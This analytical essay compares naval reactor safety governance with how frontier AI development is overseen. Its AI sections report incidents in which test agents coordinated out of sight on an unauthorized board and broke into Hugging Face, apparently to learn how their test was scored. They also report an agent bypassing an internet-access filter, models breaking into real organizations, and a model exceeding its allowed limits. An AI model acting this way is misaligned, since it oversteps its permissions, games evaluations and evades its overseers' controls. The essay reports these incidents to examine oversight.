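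One of the losses of coolant happened on the submarine *K-19* in July 1961, six months after SL-1. A pipe in the primary system sprang a major leak, and the ship had either no emergency cooling system or one that didn't work. The crew built a cooling system in a few hours, working in the reactor compartment for five to ten minutes at a time. Eight men died of acute radiation sickness, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2003). The leak probably resulted from a test before the ship entered service, when someone mistakenly raised the system to 400 atmospheres, twice its working pressure.

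All five runaway reactions happened in port or at a shipyard, with the reactor shut down and its instruments or controls not working. In February 1965 workers had just refueled *K-11* and had to lift the reactor's lid again because it wasn't sitting properly. The control rods were attached to the lid, and a beam above it was supposed to stop it from rising too far. The workers had set the beam too high, so the lid pulled the rods out far enough to start the reactor. By one account nobody understood what had happened, so a few days later they tried again, with the same result. In August 1985 a crew at Chazhma Bay, on the Pacific coast, lifted a submarine's reactor lid with the beam again badly placed. The resulting explosion damaged the hull and threw fuel out of the submarine.

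SL-1, *K-11* and Chazhma Bay were nearly the same accident, in which people raised control rods from a shut-down reactor without instruments to warn them. American naval crews learned about SL-1 in their courses. The Soviet Navy had the *K-11* accident in its own shipyard, then repeated it at Chazhma Bay 20 years later. Secrecy may well be part of the reason it didn't learn from the first accident. In 2003 Bellona was still demanding that Russia declassify its submarine accidents.

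Commanders also overruled people who knew more about the reactors. *K-27*'s reactors were cooled by a mixture of lead and bismuth that had to be cleaned of oxide particles from time to time. A cleaning was due in May 1968, but the fleet overrode the crew's protests and ordered the submarine to sea for an exercise. Particles blocked the flow to part of one core, and the fuel melted. Under the concurrence process in Rickover's organization, such an objection would at least have reached the top in writing before the submarine sailed.

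This case also supports the preference for familiar technology. Of Ølgaard's nine cooling accidents, four were in liquid-metal reactors, a type Rickover gave up after one ship. Those four don't explain the whole gap, because removing them while keeping all 7,700 reactor-years still leaves a Soviet rate of one per 640 reactor-years. Most of the others happened in early designs with weak emergency cooling, and Reistad and Ølgaard found that the risk was clearly lower in newer classes. Better engineering apparently made Soviet reactors safer without an outside regulator, although the shrinking fleet makes the improvement look larger than it was.

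The Soviet accidents also support the doubt that outsiders would notice a damaged core in mid-ocean. Little radioactivity seems to have escaped from the submarines that lost coolant, because a submarine's hull is strong, has few openings and sits in cold water that condenses the steam. In June 1989 *K-192* suffered fuel damage near Bear Island in the North Atlantic, and Norwegian authorities who sampled the water soon afterward detected little radioactivity.

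### Milton Shaw and the end of the AEC

The AEC's civilian side damaged the reputation of combining nuclear development and safety regulation in one agency more than any accident did. The AEC let construction begin on Fermi 1, a fast-breeder reactor near Detroit, even though its own advisory committee had said in 1956 that it lacked the information to be confident the reactor could run safely there.

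The United Auto Workers fought the decision up to the Supreme Court and lost. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the union's president, Walter Reuther, argued after SL-1 that the accident proved his case and pointed out that Fermi was 300 times larger. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant at Fermi and part of the fuel melted, but little radioactivity escaped. The advisers had been right to hesitate, although they hadn't predicted this failure.

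Milton Shaw, who headed reactor development at the AEC from 1964, had spent 11 years with Rickover and managed the propulsion projects for *Nautilus* and the carrier *Enterprise*. If Naval Reactors was safe because of its technical leaders, Shaw should have made the AEC's reactors safer too. He was competent, and like Rickover he preferred to settle on a few designs and engineer them strictly. He backed water-cooled reactors, which he considered proven, and the liquid-metal fast breeder, and he ended a promising experiment with a reactor fueled by molten salt.

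Critics accused Shaw of obstructing research on reactor safety and of moving money from water reactor safety to the breeder. The dispute centered on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, emergency water ran out through the simulated break instead of cooling the mock core. The AEC held long public hearings on its cooling rules, where some of its own researchers admitted to serious doubts. It tightened the rules at the end of 1973. Shaw was the strongest advocate for building reactors, and because his division paid for the safety research, he also decided which safety concerns received funding.

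A defender could say that Shaw thought good engineering prevented more accidents than research did, and that the small tests were a poor model of a real plant. Both points have some merit, but the standard objection is precisely about developers who honestly believe their designs are sound. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and he resigned in protest.

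Shaw's career suggests that having a leader trained by Rickover is not enough. At Naval Reactors he had worked on plants for a single owner, which could order a repair and pay for it. At the AEC he was promoting reactors that private utilities would own, while manufacturers were scaling up from about 200 megawatts to more than 1,000 in little over a decade. He also worked in public view at the AEC, and the hearings revealed its researchers' doubts. In a classified program without public hearings, those researchers would have had to persuade Shaw himself.

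Congress voted to break up the AEC in October 1974, giving regulation to the new NRC and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The conflict of interest between developing and regulating nuclear power was a major reason, but after the 1973 oil embargo Congress also wanted an agency to develop all kinds of energy.

Serious failures continued after the split. The NRC licensed the Three Mile Island reactor to operate about a year before it partly melted down in 1979. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant.

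Matthews and colleagues, writing for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, examined how the NRC, a separate regulator, missed the problem at Davis-Besse. The NRC knew about boric acid leaks and about corrosion but hadn't connected them. Its inspectors saw air coolers clogging with rust and didn't ask where the rust came from. The plant had ranked as the best performer in its region. This is the "independence dilemma" that worried NASA's team. The inspectors were free to object but didn't know the plant well enough to see the problem. The plant's own staff knew it better and also missed the corrosion, apparently because production came first.

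### The safety board's two opinions

In their 2004 report, Matthews and colleagues praised Naval Reactors but advised the Energy Department to separate safety authority from its programs. That looks inconsistent, because Naval Reactors combines the two.

Matthews and colleagues noted that the department had three roles at its weapons plants. It was the customer for the work, the owner that answered for accidents, and the governor that set and enforced the safety rules. A manager with a deadline might fill all three roles at once. They thought the governor's role should belong to officials at or above the level of under secretary, supported by career safety officers with technical staffs. Everyone below, including the assistant secretaries who ran the programs, would have to follow the rules and could not waive them.

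So the proposal would have kept both jobs inside the department but made a more senior official responsible for the two together. At Naval Reactors, too, project managers can't trade safety for schedule, because only the director can decide between them. The two recommendations are therefore more similar than they look, since both put one senior official in charge of safety and delivery and prevent people with delivery dates from setting their own safety rules.

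The officials in that role varied widely in quality. Most senior leaders at the department's headquarters stayed about two years, compared with eight for the director of Naval Reactors, and some field managers had no technical background. The authors wanted managers with safety responsibilities to have technical degrees and serve terms of at least five years. They may have recommended separation partly because they didn't trust the department to combine the jobs well.

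They also graded the department on 68 attributes of a safe organization. By a count of their list, it substantially met five, partly met 32 and needed improvement on 31. It did especially badly on technical staff and independent oversight. They didn't grade Naval Reactors on the same scale, so the two can't be compared directly.

Despite these grades, the weapons plants had gone without a catastrophic accident for 35 years, since a 1969 fire at the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado. Weapons plants and reactors fail in different ways, but the example shows that a self-governing organization can avoid disaster for decades even when its reviewers think it mediocre. This weakens any argument for self-regulation that relies on the naval record alone.

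### Regulators inside defense ministries

Britain's nuclear submarines are the most closely related to America's. The first, HMS *Dreadnought*, had an American reactor, and the two countries have shared naval reactor technology since 1958. But Britain separates developing reactors from regulating their safety. A civilian body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses the factories and yards where private companies build and refit the reactor plants. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, inside the Ministry of Defence, oversees the reactors on board and the naval bases.

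In 2015 the ministry placed this regulator and several others in a new Defence Safety Authority. Its creation owed a lot to the official review of a 2006 accident, in which a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that cost cuts and reorganization had distracted the ministry from safety. He called for an airworthiness regulator independent of the people who supplied and flew the aircraft. The ministry later extended independent regulation to its other dangerous activities.

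Independence inside a ministry means the regulator's staff don't work for anyone who has to deliver or operate a submarine. They can refuse permission, and a submarine program manager can't cut their pay or end their careers for it. But they and the program manager ultimately answer to the same defense secretary, who also wants submarines at sea, so the regulator is poorly protected against pressure from the secretary.

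An internal regulator doesn't necessarily keep the public informed. In January 2012, operators of a land-based test reactor at Dounreay, in Scotland, found low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water, which pointed to a tiny breach in the metal around the fuel. The Ministry of Defence told its internal regulator. Parliament didn't hear about it until March 2014, more than two years later, when the defense secretary announced that HMS *Vanguard* would be refueled as a precaution, at a cost of about £120 million.

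British reactors have had no known core melts, but this proves very little. Even at the Soviet rate, Britain and France together would have had a 35 percent chance of no core melts in the 500 reactor-years that Ølgaard counted. Their total is larger now, but still far too small to show whether an internal regulator makes submarines safer than Naval Reactors does.

Australia expects to get its first nuclear submarines from the United States in the early 2030s, and in 2024 it passed a law to create a naval nuclear safety regulator. The regulator is part of the defense portfolio but outside both the chain of command and the agency acquiring the submarines. The defense minister can direct it only in narrow circumstances involving national security. Critics wanted it to answer to a different minister because the defense minister is also responsible for acquiring the submarines.

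Australia had good reasons for separation that don't apply to Naval Reactors. It is starting without a leader like Rickover, an experienced engineering workforce or decades of operation, and it has to convince a public that has never accepted nuclear power. It will also buy finished reactors, so it loses little by keeping safety officials out of design. Its choice shows what a careful government does when it can't count on an exceptional organization, but its program won't have a safety record to judge for many years.

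### The Energy Department's test reactors

The United States has recently let one agency both promote and authorize some private reactors. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up a pilot program for test reactors outside its national laboratories, aiming to have at least three running by July 4, 2026. The department can authorize these reactors itself, so they don't need an NRC license. That August it chose 11 projects from ten companies.

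The Department of Energy is now both promoting new reactors and deciding whether they are safe enough to start, half a century after Congress split those jobs. The program has few of the conditions that protected the naval program. Its designs are new and differ from one another, its companies compete for investors, and its deadline is a political anniversary. There are reasonable arguments for the program: test reactors are mostly small, the department has authorized its own reactors for decades, and engineers learn a lot from building things.

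The results are not yet much evidence about safety. Even if all 11 reactors had started on the day the department chose them, they would have run for fewer than 13 reactor-years by now. By the rule of three, having no accidents in that time would rule out only rates above about one accident per four reactor-years. We would learn more from knowing whether the department ever made a company wait past the deadline for safety reasons than from knowing whether three reactors met it.

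### Which explanations survive

The table compares these programs with Naval Reactors. Its second column shows the lowest level at which one person or body could overrule safety in favor of development.

| Program | Where the two jobs meet | Shared with Naval Reactors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | The director | | No reported reactor accident |
| Army, SL-1 | Officials within the AEC | Same AEC division, military crews | Three deaths in 1961 |
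| Soviet Navy | Fleet commanders and the state | One customer, military crews, secrecy | 16 nuclear events to 1994 |
| AEC, civilian side | The commissioners | From 1964, a development chief trained by Rickover | Partial melt at Fermi in 1966 |
| Energy Department weapons plants | Program officials, as of 2004 | One customer, secrecy | No catastrophe from 1969 to 2004 |
| Civilian plants under the NRC | The President and Congress | Water-cooled reactors | Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse |
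| Britain | The defense secretary | Related reactors, one customer, military crews, secrecy | No known core melt |
| Australia | The defense minister | Will use related reactors | No submarines yet |
| Private test reactors | The energy secretary | Combined mandate | Too early to judge |

Secrecy has the worst record. It didn't protect the Soviet Navy, and it may have helped cause a second accident in the case of the badly placed beams. At best, it does little harm in an organization that already learns from its mistakes.

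A single mission and a single customer also can't explain Naval Reactors' safety record on their own, because the Soviet Navy had both and still had reactor accidents. The evidence gives much better support to the other half of that explanation, a plant that tolerates faults and changes slowly. In SL-1, the early Soviet submarines and Fermi, one error or blockage could quickly ruin a core.

Training remains a partial explanation for Naval Reactors' safety record. It could plausibly have prevented SL-1, but better-informed sailors would not have saved *K-27*, because its crew already knew that the reactor needed cleaning. Technical leadership also remains a possible explanation, though Shaw's career suggests that it depends on the organization around the leader. The evidence for clear responsibility is a little stronger than for leadership alone, since its absence at SL-1 is about the best-documented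 failure in any of these programs.

This evidence is far from proof. If each of the four explanations is treated as a yes-or-no feature, there are 16 possible combinations, or 32 counting whether the program separated the two jobs. The table has only nine rows, and two have no useful record yet. Rickover's claim that his principles worked only together also fits every row, because no other program had all of them.

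The most useful comparison would be a program identical to Naval Reactors except that an outsider could overrule it. Britain's program is the closest, but with about ten submarines it would need several more centuries without an accident to provide as much statistical evidence as the American record.

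## Who develops frontier AI and who polices its safety today

Private companies build frontier AI, and they mostly decide for themselves whether it is safe enough to train and release. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI each wrote their own safety policy. Several federal agencies promote, buy or test the companies' models, but hardly any can stop a company from building or releasing one.

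California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each developer still chooses what goes into its policy, so the law mainly punishes companies for failing to follow their own rules.

### Thresholds that companies write and judge

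A typical policy names some dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds at which the company must take extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High for cyberattacks needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical could break into many well-defended systems without human help, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's staff run the tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides.

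On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. It began releasing Astra two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI itself decided to release the model and to restrict access.

These ratings can involve difficult judgments. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be true, since helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon. But the evidence is about as ambiguous as the evidence on the flawed weld in the first section, and Anthropic is judging it while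 also wanting to sell the model.

Companies also bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do more of this, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these evaluators have no uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings.

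### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

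Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI was supposed to be supervising its agents, but it did not discover that they were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI then restricted its own work several times. On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened controls, Reuters reported. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

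In another incident, on September 20, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

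On September 28, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do.

These decisions must have been expensive, and there is no public sign that any government ordered them. They show that a developer will sometimes stop its own work for safety. But most of the pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI decides for itself when it has done enough to resume.

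Altman can stop a training run or a release, and he answers to OpenAI's board. A Safety and Security Committee, which he is not on, can also halt a release. Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, it can do this even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The foundation then owned about a quarter of the company, so it stood to gain from its commercial success.

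### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Risk Reports and on published plans for safety work called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

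This change is defensible because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one get ahead. But the change removes the promise in a close race, when companies are probably most tempted to accept weak safeguards.

Even so, Anthropic has paused some work since then. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

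Anthropic's policy has traditionally left final decisions on training and release to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Amodei answers to the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors. The trust can therefore change who supervises Amodei, but it doesn't approve each model.

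Less is public about how Google, Meta and xAI make these decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He controls most of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders could not have outvoted him if he had decided to release it.

### The Commerce Department's three roles

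The Commerce Department promotes American AI, tests it and can restrict who uses it. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) made it national policy to get American AI adopted worldwide. The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up a program that helps companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. The department also enforces export controls.

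Its testing is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its latest name reflects President Donald Trump's September 29, 2026, order that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and imposes nothing on private companies.

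By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what a model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

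The agreements are voluntary, so a company that refuses to submit a model breaks no law. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that Meta had still not joined in late June and that the White House was pressing it to. The center can't block a release if a model does badly. The center also has no permanent basis in law. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give it one, but as of May Congress had passed none.

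The center is also small and has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April. The administration forced him out after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST was filling in as of November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

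The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Naval Reactors has requested about seven times the center's budget for its federal supervisory staff alone.

The center has also moved closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

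Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that officials might soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't easily check, because the center has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. In August, Congress began asking why it stopped.

### A voluntary test with a secret threshold

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days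 before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials choose those partners together.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window and that another would have made the review mandatory. The signed order does not require the review, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

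The administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August but kept them confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive." The public has no way to know what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

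The NSA's director also has a combined mandate, though a small one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that he both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might decline to take part, the threshold might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short.

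The timing also leaves a gap, because the 30 days come before a release, and the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents internally. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but it doesn't have to.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could cut off a model anyway. On June 12 Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling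 both models for every customer.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls are binding law, and a willful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The June order didn't prevent this use of them, because its ban on licensing applied only to its own testing program and left agencies' existing powers under other laws intact.

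Customers regained access to Fable on July 1 after 19 days without it, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent that time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can't tell from this whether the government found a dangerous flaw or whether Anthropic fixed one.

This is the clearest recent case of the US government stopping a frontier developer from offering a model. The directive didn't ban training, though it denied Anthropic's foreign employees access to the two models. Lutnick's department, which could impose these controls, was also responsible for helping American companies sell AI abroad.

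### The Pentagon as customer

On June 5 Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable. Companies have to meet such requirements only if they want to sell to these agencies.

A powerful customer can also press a developer to weaken its limits and punish it for refusing. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. The designation bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian," but the case was still unresolved in June. The dispute was about how the military could use the model,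 not whether the model was defective, but Anthropic considered the restriction a matter of safety.

### The Energy Department as developer and possible examiner

The Department of Energy, which houses the civilian half of Naval Reactors, develops AI for science. In November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which requires the department to combine its supercomputers and research data on one platform. Its researchers are to use the platform to train scientific models and build agents that can help run experiments. These systems are more specialized than the general-purpose models OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but both companies have agreed to work with the department on the mission. The order places no safety rules on private developers.

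The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would also create a program in the department to test the companies' models. Developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law. If it did, the department would develop some AI itself, work with the companies on the Genesis Mission, and decide whether those companies could release their most capable models.

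### The White House accord and Clayton's task force

On September 29, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to work with independent auditors. They also promised to keep their AI from trying to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

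The companies met with the administration again in early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that they had promised to set up internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to oversee the teams and judge whether the companies are keeping the accord. It is to hold its first meeting by January 31, 2027.

The accord appears to have no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding." Signing was voluntary, and the government has announced no penalty for breaking it. Arnold & Porter notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might hold a careless developer to that standard, but only after the harm had occurred.

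Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the government's personnel office. Trump's announcement gave the group no specific authority, and none of the documents released with the announcement gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

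Its main purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, though Trump also told it to protect Americans. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in the technology industry. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). He argued that being first would also help the country deal with the dangers. As director of national intelligence, he also coordinates the work of the intelligence agencies. The official responsible for keeping the country ahead in AI therefore has some influence over the NSA, which sets the threshold for testing models.

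The Justice Department has stronger legal powers. It set up its own task force in October to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also advises on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation." Prosecutors can bring charges against someone who uses AI to break into a computer. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it may not cover a developer whose AI agents broke in against the developer's wishes.

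### Who can stop what

The table leaves out the Justice Department, which acts after a suspected crime.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Who can stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI | OpenAI | Its staff and invited evaluators | Altman and the board; the safety committee can halt releases |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its staff and invited evaluators | Amodei and the board |
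| Federal testing | Private companies | The NSA for the cyber threshold; CAISSI for its own tests | The NSA and CAISSI | Only the companies |
| Export controls | Private companies | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by restricting access |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | The signers, with the White House | Internal teams, hired auditors and a committee | Only the companies |
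| Genesis Mission | Energy Department and its partners | Energy Department | Energy Department | The energy secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if passed | Private companies | Congress and the Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department, by blocking releases |

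## Whether the conditions behind the naval record could hold for frontier AI

Nobody in frontier AI has the powers of the director of Naval Reactors. Altman or Amodei can order more tests and pay for them, but a rival may release its own model in the meantime. The secretary of commerce can cut off a model's foreign users but can't repair the model. People who want to change this disagree about whether to put development and safety under one authority, separate them, or place outsiders inside the companies.

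Their main proposals draw on banking, aviation, civilian reactors and nuclear weapons control. Applying the Naval Reactors record to those proposals is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections.

Broader comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and changes quickly and unpredictably. They add that people disagree about how dangerous it is.

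The first objection is weaker when AI is compared with naval reactors instead of bombs, because a reactor is a useful machine that people have to run safely every day. The objections about private companies and speed are at least as strong for reactors as for bombs. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when it fails, because we learn why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

### One body that builds and decides

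The people who train a model know what went wrong during training and which of their own fixes they don't trust. Outside reviewers have often arrived just before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants a bigger role inside AI companies, so it has an interest in saying this, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's own testing.

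An outside regulator might also spend a year writing a rule for a kind of model that companies have stopped building. A body that built the models could change its tests in the same week that it changed the models. It would also control the computers, so it could stop a training run, retrain the model and accept the delay. This is Rickover's case for undivided responsibility, applied to AI. At least three designs would put it into practice.

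#### A state-run project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, examined the most complete version. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year studying how the US government could build AI much more capable than people at every task. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. They chose it for its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation, rather than for its part in running Naval Reactors.

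Such a project would have one customer, public funding and no shares to sell. It might also have something like the reactor safety section at Naval Reactors. A former intelligence executive suggested a full-time official for AI control, and Harris and Harris want the official to have technical expertise, some authority over development and deployment, and direct access to the project's leaders. They warn that signs of losing control could be ambiguous and easy to dismiss, the same problem as with the flawed weld.

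Most of the energy, defense and security specialists interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. Frontier AI moves too fast for that, and a project has to commit people and money quickly. Rickover's office moved quickly in the 1950s, but it had an unusual leader and a technology that needed years of construction.

The project would also replace commercial pressure with military pressure. Harris and Harris want the United States to establish a substantial lead over China and delay Chinese progress. In 1968 the Soviet fleet sent *K-27* to sea for an exercise despite its crew's objections. A project director who thought China was three months behind would have a far stronger reason than an exercise to overrule his engineers.

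A long lead would ease that pressure, but the project might not be able to keep one. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies had defeated its secrecy. Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research.

#### Gradual control of the companies

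Other writers expect the government to take control of the companies gradually without owning them, a process some call soft nationalization. It could start with reporting requirements and government liaisons in the companies' offices. Later the government might claim board seats, approve executive appointments or require permission for large training runs. These writers think outright nationalization is unlikely because several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built AI into the rest of their businesses. They are mainly forecasting what the government will do for national security, and they don't claim that gradual control would prevent accidents.

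The events of 2026 fit the forecast fairly well. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency each found a way to influence frontier developers. But they have different aims, and none has to answer for whether a model is safe. That arrangement is closer to SL-1, where the contractor and several AEC offices shared responsibility, than to Naval Reactors. For the naval comparison to apply, the government would have to give these agencies' powers over developers to a single office with its own engineers and a long-serving head.

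#### A technical authority inside each company

A third design would leave the companies private and give one senior engineer in each technical authority over safety. This engineer would write the requirements for training models, testing them and giving them access to tools, and nobody could depart from those requirements without the engineer's signature. The chief engineer in SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to prevent flooding in submarines, has a similar job.

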